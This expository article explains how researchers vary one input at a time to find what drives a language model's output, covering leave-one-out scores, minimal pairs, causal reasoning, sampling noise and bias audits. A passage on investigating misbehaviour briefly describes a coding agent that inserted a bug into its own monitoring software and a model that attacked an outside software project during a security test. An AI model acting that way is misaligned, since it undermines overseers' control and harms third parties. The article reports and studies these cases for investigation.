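# What changing one input at a time shows about which inputs drive a model's output

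## What is a one-factor-at-a-time test of a model's inputs?

A one-factor-at-a-time test is an experiment to find out what a model's output depends on, where a model is any program that turns an input into an output. The experimenter runs the model, changes one thing in the input, leaves the rest the same, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. Many of the models researchers now test this way are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write a response to a piece of text called the prompt. Such a model computes its response with billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from looking at those numbers which words of the prompt mattered. But anyone who can use the model can easily edit the prompt and run it again.

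*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes the model as a function $f$ that takes a list of parts, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns the output $f(x)$. The *factor* is the part or property of the input that the experimenter varies, and the *background* is everything in the input that stays fixed.

The experimenter decides what counts as a part. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) divide a text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words, and exclude pieces of no interest, such as punctuation. A factor can also be a property rather than a stretch of text, such as a patient's stated sex, which may appear in a dozen places in the notes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) vary factors such as the calendar date of a scenario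 and whether the AI in it faces replacement in *Propensity Inference*, a study of unsanctioned behaviour by language models.

To compare two outputs, the experimenter needs a number for each, the *output measure*. The *single-factor effect* is then a subtraction:

$$\Delta_i(x) = f(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - f(x_1, \dots, x_i', \dots, x_n)$$

Here $x_i'$ is what replaces $x_i$ in the second run, which may be another value or nothing. A positive effect means that the original factor raised the measure. The other parts of the input have the same values in both runs, but $\Delta_i$ can still depend on what those values are.

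The crudest way to measure the output is to score the answer 1 if it matches the original answer and 0 if not. A finer measure is the answer's probability. A language model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely any given response was. Researchers usually take logarithms, because the probability of a long response is a product of many small numbers. In the second run, the researcher computes the probability of the original response under the edited prompt instead of generating a new response. Some companies release only the text their models write, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues handle those models by scoring how similar the new response is to the old one.

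Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a lie in one run and the truth in the next. The natural measure of such behaviour is therefore a rate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, draw 30 responses to each prompt and count how many show the behaviour. A change in the rate can be measured in percentage points or in odds. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds about fivefold and the second by less than 1.2. Järviniemi and colleagues report odds for this reason.

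### Deleting one sentence at a time

Suppose a prompt has four sentences and a question. *The parcel left Rotterdam on Monday. Delivery takes three days. The parcel weighs two kilos. The driver does not work on Sundays. On which day will the parcel arrive?* The model answers "Thursday". The experimenter records the probability of that answer, then deletes each sentence in turn, putting the previous one back each time. The question stays in place throughout. With invented numbers, the record might look like this:

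| Sentence deleted | Probability of "Thursday" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| The parcel left Rotterdam on Monday. | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Delivery takes three days. | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The parcel weighs two kilos. | 0.81 | −0.01 |
| The driver does not work on Sundays. | 0.76 | 0.04 |

Each drop in probability is a single-factor effect. Sorting the sentences by this effect puts the day of departure first, followed by the delivery time, the driver's Sundays, and the weight. The weight has a negative effect because deleting it made "Thursday" slightly more likely. The two largest drops, where the probability fell by factors of five and four, are 1.61 and 1.39 in natural logarithms, and the ranking stays the same.

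Researchers call this procedure leave-one-out. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it for language models as above, with the drop in the logarithm of the response's probability as the score. It takes one run per sentence plus one for the full text. Five runs take little compute, but scoring a prompt of many pages can take far more than writing the response did. To reduce the number of runs, their system first deletes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. It can also use a smaller model in place of the large one.

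*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) goes further and estimates the result of every single deletion from a number of runs that does not grow with prompt length. The guarantee holds only if the measure changes smoothly enough as the model's attention to individual tokens is reduced. All of these shortcuts approximate the same subtraction, so they share any flaws it has.

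### Ablations, minimal pairs and internal edits

In an *ablation*, the experimenter removes a factor, for example by deleting a sentence, or replaces it with something meant to carry no information, such as a blank. The choice of replacement can affect the result. The alternative is a *minimal pair*, two well-formed inputs that differ only in the feature under study.

An example from Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on interpreting language models, shows the difference between deleting an input and changing it. A model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", where English requires "is". The likely cause is the plural noun just before the verb. Deleting that noun leaves "The key to the", after which no verb makes sense, so the probability of "are" would probably fall whatever had caused the mistake. Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" leaves an ordinary phrase and changes only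 the noun's number.

An ablation measures the effect of a factor's presence, while a minimal pair measures the effect of changing its value. A minimal pair often lets the experimenter make a more specific prediction. For example, if the parcel leaves on Tuesday instead of Monday, "Thursday" should become less likely and "Friday" in particular should become more likely.

Neither edit changes the model itself. Researchers can also intervene on a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, for instance by setting one of them to zero. Or they can remove an example from the training data and train the model again. Zhang and colleagues point out that all these methods remove something and see what changes. But the conclusions are about different things. Changing the input can reveal that a model used a word, but how the model used it is a question about the internals.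 Bau Lab recommends combining the two kinds of study.

### Where the practice comes from

The advice to vary one thing at a time is much older than neural networks, and so is the case against it. In the 1920s, people who ran field trials liked to say that one should put a single question to Nature at a time. Ronald Fisher, then a statistician at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, attacked the saying in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). In the wording that Quote Project gives, he called it "wholly mistaken", because a single question will often get no answer until some other topic has come up. For example, the effect of a fertiliser may depend on the variety of wheat, and a trial that varies only the fertiliser cannot show this. Fisher preferred to vary several factors in one experiment, which statisticians call a factorial design.

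The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it means two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings. "Pat" and "bat" are a minimal pair, which shows that English distinguishes *p* from *b*. Linguists compare sentences that differ in one grammatical feature in the same way.

Researchers began applying this kind of test to neural networks in the 2010s. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surrounding scenery. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, moved the square step by step across the image, and recorded the probability the network gave the correct label at each position. The resulting map shows where covering the image lowers that probability.

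Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same test to words. They took networks trained to judge the sentiment of short texts, erased one word, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They also examined words with negative scores, whose removal improved the judgement, because these words had been misleading the network. In addition to editing inputs, they edited the network's internals by erasing individual hidden units. In a further experiment, they searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would flip the decision, which goes beyond changing one factor at a time.

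### Who runs these tests now

Bias auditors use one-factor-at-a-time tests. The factor is a trait such as sex or ethnicity, and the background is the rest of a job application or a patient's notes. The auditor changes the trait, keeps the qualifications or symptoms the same, and checks whether the model's recommendation changes. Bau Lab gives a related example from translation. Translating "The doctor asked the nurse to help" into Italian requires choosing grammatical genders, and a researcher may want to know which English words drive the choice.

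A second group wants to trace answers to their sources. Many systems search a collection of documents and paste what they find into the prompt before the model responds, and a reader may want to know which passage, if any, the answer rests on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues named this task context attribution in *ContextCite* (2024). Deletion is also used there to evaluate other methods. Researchers remove the passages that a method ranks highest, all together, and measure how far the log-probability of the original response falls. Liaw and colleagues list some practical uses for context attribution, which include crediting the sources that contributed, cutting context that did not, and sometimes catching a poisoning attack, in which someone plants text to mislead the model.

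The newest use of these tests is to work out why a model misbehaved. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that has put a bug into the software that monitors it. The cause could be sabotage or confusion, and the act looks the same either way. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, describes investigating such cases by reading the model's written reasoning for hypotheses about the cause, then changing the environment to test them. In one of Aditya and Gerson's set-ups, a model has to polish a funding email for a company whose files reveal that its main client uses the product for mass surveillance. Sometimes the model adds a warning to the investors. The researchers replace the surveillance material with something mundane, or change the country from Myanmar to Sweden, and count the warnings again.

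Karvonen and colleagues have automated this kind of work. One model flags odd behaviour in another, and an agent then tests five to fifteen prompt edits to find out what drives it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to a real incident. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside software project during a security test. The investigators edited the summary of the model's earlier work and resumed the task in simulation. They often made several edits at once, so those runs were not strictly one-factor tests.

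### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who runs the parcel test might say that the answer depends on the Monday sentence. The most modest reading of that claim is that the answer depends on the sentence in this particular prompt, where removing it and keeping the other three sentences and the question lowers "Thursday" from 0.80 to 0.16. This reading matches what a single-factor test measures, which is the effect of changing one input against one background.

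A claim that the output depends on an input *in general* covers many backgrounds. The sentence about Sundays hardly mattered in the example above, but it should have decided the answer if the parcel had left on a Thursday, because three days later is a Sunday. Researchers therefore test general claims on many cases. Li and colleagues average a word's effect over all the test examples that contain it. Järviniemi and colleagues build eleven simulated work settings, draw the values of twelve factors at random and independently of one another, and fit a regression that can give each factor one effect across all the settings. Such an average can still be small when the effect in particular prompts is large, for instance when the input raises the measure in some prompts and lowers it in others.

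The table doesn't show how much of the output each input *accounts for*. If the Monday sentence supplied 0.64 of the 0.80, the delivery time would supply another 0.60, and the two together would exceed the whole. The model needs both facts to work out the day, so deleting either one removes most of the 0.80, and the same loss appears in the table twice. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns leave-one-out scores into fractions by setting negative drops to zero and dividing each remaining drop by their sum. For the logarithmic drops in the parcel example, this gives 53%, 45% and 2%, with nothing for the weight. The division makes these figures add up to 100% however the sentences work together.

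Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a more principled way to divide the credit. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a part to different subsets of the others, while leave-one-out measures only the effect of deleting it from the full prompt. For example, the credit can be divided between just the two important sentences, with the other two always kept in the prompt. If the probability is 0.14 with both important sentences removed, adding the Monday sentence raises it by 0.06 when the delivery time is missing and by 0.64 when it is present, an average of 0.35. The same calculation for the delivery time gives 0.31. The two values add up to 0.66, which is exactly the difference between 0.14 and the full prompt's 0.80. But dividing the credit among all four sentences takes sixteen versions of the prompt, compared with five for leave-one-out, and each added sentence doubles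 the sixteen.

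## What does a changed output prove?

If a deterministic model gives different outputs for two inputs that differ only in factor $i$, its output depends on $i$ at that background. One pair of runs is enough to prove this, because the claim is only that changing $i$ can change the output there. More pairs can show whether $i$ also matters at other backgrounds.

Computer scientists use such a pair to define what it means for an input to matter. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies functions that turn a string of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. It calls a position in the string relevant if there is at least one string where flipping that position alone flips the result. The definition doesn't depend on how often this happens, so a word that changes a model's answer in one prompt out of a billion is relevant.

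A changed output proves that the output depends on the edit as a whole. If deleting a sentence also leaves a later "it" with nothing to refer to, the broken reference may have changed the output, so showing that the sentence's content mattered takes further work.

### Why the dependence is causal

A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but changing the reading by hand wouldn't cause a storm, because air pressure drives both the reading and the weather. Cases like this have led some philosophers to explain causation in terms of manipulation. On their account, $X$ causes $Y$ if $Y$ would change under the right sort of manipulation of $X$. Manipulations of this sort are called interventions, and James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes attempts to define them.

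The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. To intervene on $X$, Pearl replaces the equation for $X$ with $X = x$ and leaves every other equation alone. Editing a prompt does the same thing. The edited prompt contains "Tuesday" because the experimenter typed it, whatever reasons the original author had for writing "Monday".

Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock take a different approach and list four conditions that an intervention on $X$ must meet before a change in $Y$ counts as an effect of $X$. A deterministic model meets them almost automatically:

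| Condition on the intervention | When the experimenter edits a model's input |
|---|---|
| It alone fixes the value of $X$ | The input contains whatever the experimenter put there |
| It does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$ | The model receives nothing from the experimenter except the input |
| Nothing that causes it also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$ | The experimenter's reasons for the edit can reach the output only through the edit |
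| It leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged | The rest of the input, the model and its settings stay the same |

These conditions are hard to meet in experiments on people. Patients who take a useless drug may recover because they know they are being treated, in which case the treatment affected the outcome, but not through the drug. An experimenter who looks at the weather before setting the barometer dial breaks the third condition. Comparing prompts written by different users breaks it too, since people who write "please" may also ask different questions.

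The conditions can still fail in practice. A company may replace the model between the two runs. A chat product may insert the date or notes from earlier conversations into the prompt without showing them. A second test in the same conversation also includes the first one in its input. Testers can avoid these problems by starting each run afresh, fixing the model version and, where possible, alternating the original and edited prompts.

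A deterministic program also avoids what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it on the same occasion, so a trial has to compare different people. We can run the program on both inputs, and rerunning it on the first would give the same output as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the effect in deterministic cases as the difference between the values $Y$ would take under two settings of $X$, in stated background circumstances. For a model, that difference is the single-factor effect $\Delta_i(x)$.

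### Stepping from one input to the other

Now suppose two long prompts get different answers and differ in many places. Line them up so that they differ in $m$ slots, with a blank wherever one prompt has a word and the other has none. Then turn the first prompt into the second, one slot at a time:

$$x = x_0,\; x_1,\; x_2,\; \dots,\; x_m = y$$

Suppose two inputs give different outputs, and we turn the first input into the second by changing one factor at a time. At least one step must change the output, because otherwise the last output would equal the first. The inputs before and after that step differ in only one factor, so whenever two outputs differ, some one-factor-at-a-time test would find an effect.

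For instance, a model answers "Thursday" for a two-kilo parcel that leaves on Monday and takes three days, and "Saturday" for a five-kilo parcel that leaves on Tuesday and takes four. Changing the weight first leaves the answer at "Thursday". Changing the delivery time gives "Friday", and changing the day of departure then gives "Saturday". Two of the three steps changed the answer, although the argument proves only that at least one must.

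A binary search can find a step that changes the output without running every prompt on the path. It starts with the prompt halfway along. If that prompt's output differs from the output for $x$, the first half of the path contains a step that changes the output. If not, it must differ from the output for $y$, so the second half contains one. The search keeps that half and repeats. *Testing Unateness Nearly Optimally* (2019), a paper on a property of yes-or-no functions, uses this search, and the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. For a thousand differing words, the search takes at most ten runs after the two that showed the difference, while going word by word could take 999. The search also works on blocks of text, and *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2019) gives the number of runs as $\lceil \log_2 r \rceil$ for $r$ blocks. With forty paragraphs,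 six runs are enough to find one that affects the output.

Software engineers use a related method called delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program until only the part responsible is left. *How Much Prompt Is Enough* (2026) applies it to few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples for the model to imitate, in order to find out how many of the examples the model needs.

Halving finds only one step where the output changes. If several factors could each have changed it, the order of the steps determines which one is found. That factor is also tested against a background the experimenter didn't choose, a mix of words from the two prompts that may be gibberish. The result holds for the model on that mix, but finding out whether the factor mattered in the original prompt requires testing it there.

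Chen and colleagues repeat the search to find one relevant factor after another. Their simplest algorithm draws an input at random and changes a random subset of the factors that it has not yet found relevant. If the output changes, halving picks out a new relevant factor. Checking whether at most $k$ of $n$ factors matter, leaving aside a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, takes a number of runs that grows as $k/\varepsilon + k \log n$, so adding irrelevant factors increases the number of runs only slightly. They also prove that, in their setting, any method that fixes its edits in advance needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with $k$, so it is essential to choose each test based on earlier results.

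Testing one input at a time, at every setting of the other inputs, would therefore find every relevant input, including words that matter only in combination. If the output changes only when two words have both changed, then changing either word has an effect once the other has changed.

Tests at one background don't give that guarantee. The sentence about Sundays, for example, barely mattered for a parcel that left on a Monday. An input can also have no effect because another input already produces the same effect. Nobody can try every background. If each sentence in a thirty-sentence prompt can be present or absent, there are $2^{29}$, or about 537 million, backgrounds for each sentence.

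### When the model samples its output

When a model draws its tokens at random, a single pair of different responses doesn't prove that the edit had an effect. The prompt determines the probability of each response, so the effect of changing one input is a difference between two probabilities or two averages.

The obvious way to find out what a model would have written without some sentence is to delete the sentence and run the model again. But the new run has new random draws as well as a new prompt, and one might object that it doesn't show what would have happened on the original occasion. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that rerunning is correct all the same. Suppose the model answered $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that it would have answered $y^*$, had the prompt been $x^*$, is

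$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The right-hand side is how often the model answers $y^*$ to $x^*$, which does not depend on the original answer $y$. Beckers proves this result from the fact that each new token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. Once the prompt changes, the model chooses every token in a context that never occurred in the original run, so that run gives no information about those choices. The proof would fail for a system where each state depends only on the one before, because an altered run could return to the original path.

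The proof treats the draws as truly random, but a computer calculates them from a starting number called a seed, which might come from the clock. The model's output could therefore depend on the day it was run. Beckers regards such details as irrelevant to what people want to know about a language model. I see no reason to disagree for the purpose of testing inputs, because a researcher who asks whether a sentence matters is not asking about the clock.

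### How many responses are enough?

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 12 of 20 responses to a prompt, and in 7 of 20 after an edit. The rates are 60% and 35%, a difference of 25 percentage points. With $n$ responses to each prompt, the standard 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_2 \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1) + \hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n}}$$

If many researchers repeated the experiment, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. Here the square root is 0.153, and the interval runs from about −5 to 55 points. The edit may have done nothing, or its effect may be twice as large as it looked. With 200 responses to each prompt and the same rates, the interval is about 15 to 35 points, which leaves little doubt that the edit lowered the rate. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many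 responses.

With the 30 responses per prompt that Karvonen and colleagues use, the confidence interval for the difference between two rates extends about 25 points in each direction when both rates are near 50%, so a test of that size can detect only large effects. Rare behaviour is even harder to detect, because if a model does something in 1% of its responses, a sample of 30 will include no examples of it about three times in four.

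To use the formula, a researcher must choose a behaviour to count. A researcher who doesn't know in advance what an edit might change can use the method in *What's the Difference* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It searches two sets of responses for token patterns that systematically distinguish them and separates these from random variation. The researcher then reads the responses with those patterns in mind.

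Testing many factors creates false alarms. If a prompt has twenty sentences, none of which has any effect, and we test each one independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will appear to matter is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For twenty tests, this makes each confidence interval about one and a half times as wide, and getting back the old width takes about 2.4 times as many responses. It often takes fewer responses to screen all the sentences with a few responses each, then test the most promising ones again with new responses. The second test needs new responses because the largest effects in a noisy screening are partly luck and tend to shrink when retested.

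Noise also weakens the halving search. If each of ten decisions has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. There may also be no single large step to find, because a rate can change gradually along the path, whereas a deterministic answer has to switch at some step. If replacing ten sentences one at a time lowers a rate by 25 points in total, we can be sure only that some step lowers it by at least 2.5 points. Measuring a rate difference to within 2.5 points takes about 3,000 responses per prompt when the rates are near 50%.

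### Using the same random draws for both prompts

Another way to reduce the noise is to keep the luck the same in both runs. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total:

$$t_i = \arg\max_t \left( \log d_{i,t} + u_{i,t} \right)$$

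Here $d_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ at position $i$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the random number. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the model picks each token with exactly its probability. The experimenter can then edit the text and run the model again with the same random numbers. Suppose the model picked "A" when "A" had probability 0.6 and "B" had 0.4. If the edit raises "A" to 0.7 and lowers "B" to 0.3, the second run is certain to pick "A" again.

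With the draws fixed, the response is again a function of the text, so a single pair of responses can again prove that an edit had an effect. If the two responses differ, the edit must have changed the probability of some token. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for a story about a captain, changed the captain's name from Lyra to Maeve after the first sentence, and had the model continue. With new draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the old draws, Maeve sailed the same seas in search of the same island, but she regained a lost love, whereas Lyra had found gold and lost her crew. The captain's name therefore affected the story, but so did names of ships and stray adjectives. Almost any edit changes some probability slightly, so the size of the effect usually matters more than proof that it exists.

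Each random draw has to stay matched to the same token. Reusing the seed isn't enough when the experimenter restarts a response partway through, as with Maeve, because the restarted run would use the first draw for a later token. Chatzi and colleagues therefore save the state of the random number generator at every token. But if the new response gains or loses a word, later draws still stop lining up with the words they originally produced.

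The second response shows what the model would have written on the same occasion only under certain assumptions about how the sampler works. Suppose a behaviour appears in 30% of responses with a certain sentence in the prompt and in 50% without it, and that it appeared in one response with the sentence. Beckers shows that under one sampler with these rates, the behaviour would never have appeared in that case without the sentence, while under another it always would have. On Beckers's account, the probability that it would have appeared is 50%, and no experiment on the rates could favour either sampler. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) also notes that two causal models can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about individual cases. It uses Gumbel draws partly because there is a precedent in research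 on decision-making.

Shared draws are easier to defend as a way of saving runs. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use them to compare two models on the same questions, and need up to 75% fewer samples. Their formula works equally well for one model and two prompts. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two responses, then

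$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R - R') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R')$$

The saving comes from the covariance, which is positive if the same draws tend to produce the behaviour under both prompts. In the example with rates of 60% and 35%, the variance with separate draws is 0.4675. In the best case, every set of draws that produces the behaviour under the prompt with the lower rate also produces it under the other prompt. The variance then falls to 0.1875, so 40% as many responses give the same precision. Long responses will usually save less, because the two texts diverge. The method also requires control over the sampler, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't give.

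### Why temperature zero is not always deterministic

Most samplers have a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Even at zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and should in theory be deterministic, the same prompt often produces different outputs, so a single pair may not be enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, an open model, produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

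The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, so other people's requests can alter a response. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed doesn't help, since a seed controls only the random draws.

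A tiny error can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. In one case from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the responses diverged from there. Yuan, Li and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format.

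Reading probabilities directly avoids the cascade, but rounding can still change them. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this variation is negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The fall from 0.80 to 0.76 in the parcel table is therefore worth checking by running both prompts again.

An experimenter can check for this problem by running the unedited prompt several times. If the output varies, a single changed output after an edit doesn't show that the edit caused the change, and the experimenter has to compare how often each output occurs with and without the edit. The alternative is to make the server deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in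 SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a widely used serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature zero.

That option exists for people who run the model themselves, but customers of a hosted model may not even be able to choose the temperature. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's model on Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no temperature setting, so anyone who tests it there has to collect enough responses to compare rates.

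## When can a change be credited to the factor that was meant to vary?

If changing "male" to "female" in a patient's notes changes a model's diagnosis, the output depends on that word, but most people who run this test want to know whether it depends on the patient's sex. The notes could also express the patient's sex with "a 45-year-old woman", with "she" and "her", or with a first name. The experimenter knows exactly which words each edit changes, but each edit also changes features unrelated to sex, such as how common the words are, and a language model can respond to those too.

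When $X$ is the patient's sex rather than the text itself, the edit can also affect the output through its wording, which would break the condition that an intervention must not bypass $X$. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) describes the general problem that whatever the experimenter assigned "may not be precisely the treatment".

Epidemiologists face this problem when people can carry out the same treatment in different ways. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for at least three months and others stop sooner, so a study of "starting" mixes treatments whose effects on the child may differ. Epidemiologists call the assumption that such differences don't matter *treatment variation irrelevance*. For a prompt, let $f(x, a, k)$ be the output measure when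 the background is $x$ and the factor has the value $a$, expressed in the wording $k$. The assumption is then that

$$f(x, a, k) = f(x, a, k')$$

for any two wordings $k$ and $k'$ of the same value. If it holds, the effect of the patient's sex at a given background is a single number. If it fails, the effect depends on which wordings the experimenter happened to compare.

*Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) calls a variable a "compound treatment" when each of its values can occur in many specific versions. Similarly, a *compound edit* changes the intended factor together with other features of the text. Almost every edit is compound to some degree, because the experimenter has to put every factor into words.

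### Comparing the edit with a paraphrase

One way to check whether the intended factor caused a change is to measure how much the output moves when only the wording changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Compared to What?* with 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that describe a patient and offer four answers. They kept questions about diagnosis and dropped any where sex was clinically relevant. When they swapped all the gendered words, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they instead paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. Without that comparison, an auditor might report that the patient's sex alters about one diagnosis in seven.

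The paraphrase here is a *reference edit*, a change of similar size that should not matter. The gap of 0.8 percentage points is about seven questions out of 919 and is not statistically significant. A larger model of the same family changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after the sex swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. That gap is significant (p = 0.038), so the swap had an effect on the larger model beyond that of rewording. That additional effect is 1.4 percentage points, much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

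The reference edit has to be about as large as the edit under test. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens, and asked a model whether each patient could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a sex swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 20% would therefore understate the swap's effect, while using a one-word paraphrase as the reference for a thorough rewrite would exaggerate the effect of the rewrite.

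GPT-5.2 wrote a paraphrase to match each sex swap in size, changing the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point. In one description, the swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". The share of tokens is only a rough measure of size, because an adverb and a symptom can each take up one token.

The effect of a change and the variation between repeated runs also have to be measured with the same statistic. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) varied the names on job applications, loan applications and medical records across six demographic groups. In an early draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But the average range of six random draws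 from a normal distribution is about 2.25 times the average range of two, so a ratio of about 2.25 would be expected even with no disparity.

### What each measure of change can detect

The share of prompts on which the answer changes is called the *flip rate*. It ignores any change in the model's confidence that leaves the answer the same. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the probabilities of all the possible answers before and after the edit. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, then

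$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. The change in log-odds, which is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" after the edit minus the logarithm before, also has a direction. For a yes-or-no question, the three measures compare as follows:

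| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.007 | −0.40 |

The only change that flips the answer is the smallest of the three by both other measures. Jensen-Shannon divergence detects all three changes but gives the same value for a rise and the corresponding fall.

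If the researcher suspects that an edit pushes the output in a particular direction, a regression can estimate the average push:

$$\Delta_j = \beta d_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the difference in log-odds between the swapped version of text $j$ and its reference version, $d_j$ is $+1$ if the swap was to female and $-1$ if it was to male, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the remainder. A negative $\beta$ means swaps to female lowered the log-odds and swaps to male raised them.

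Yang and colleagues used this regression on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked Qwen3-32B to identify each person's profession in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, and swapped the gendered words. Making a biography female cut the odds of "professor" by almost 40% ($\beta$ was about −0.5). Yet the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, which on its own might suggest almost no bias. Answers rarely flipped because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit was usually too small to change the answer. For a smaller Qwen3 model on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the excess in flips was not significant, but the regression still easily detected the shift.

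A signed average can detect an effect that the other measures miss. Suppose that rewording a prompt moves the log-odds up or down at random with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the factor adds a constant shift of $0.1\sigma$ in one direction. The root-mean-square movement grows from $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}\,\sigma$, an increase of half of one per cent, which hardly any test would detect. In the average over 1,000 prompts, however, the random part shrinks to about $0.03\sigma$, and the constant shift is about three times as large.

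A signed average can miss a factor whose effects cancel out across prompts. A measure of size can detect such a factor, but only if its effects are fairly large compared with the effect of rewording. If the factor's signed effects have a standard deviation of $0.5\sigma$, the typical change in output is only 12% larger than with rewording alone.

### Repeating an earlier audit with a reference edit

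MedPerturb is a dataset for testing whether medical advice from language models changes when it shouldn't. Its creators reported that changes of gender and style affected models more than they did human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. They asked the models whether each patient could manage at home, whether the patient should visit a clinic, and whether resources such as lab tests were needed. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping gendered words, removing them, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations.

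Each combination had five measures of change, which gave 120 comparisons with a matched paraphrase. Only 5 were significant after a Bonferroni correction, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a detectably larger effect than a paraphrase on any question.

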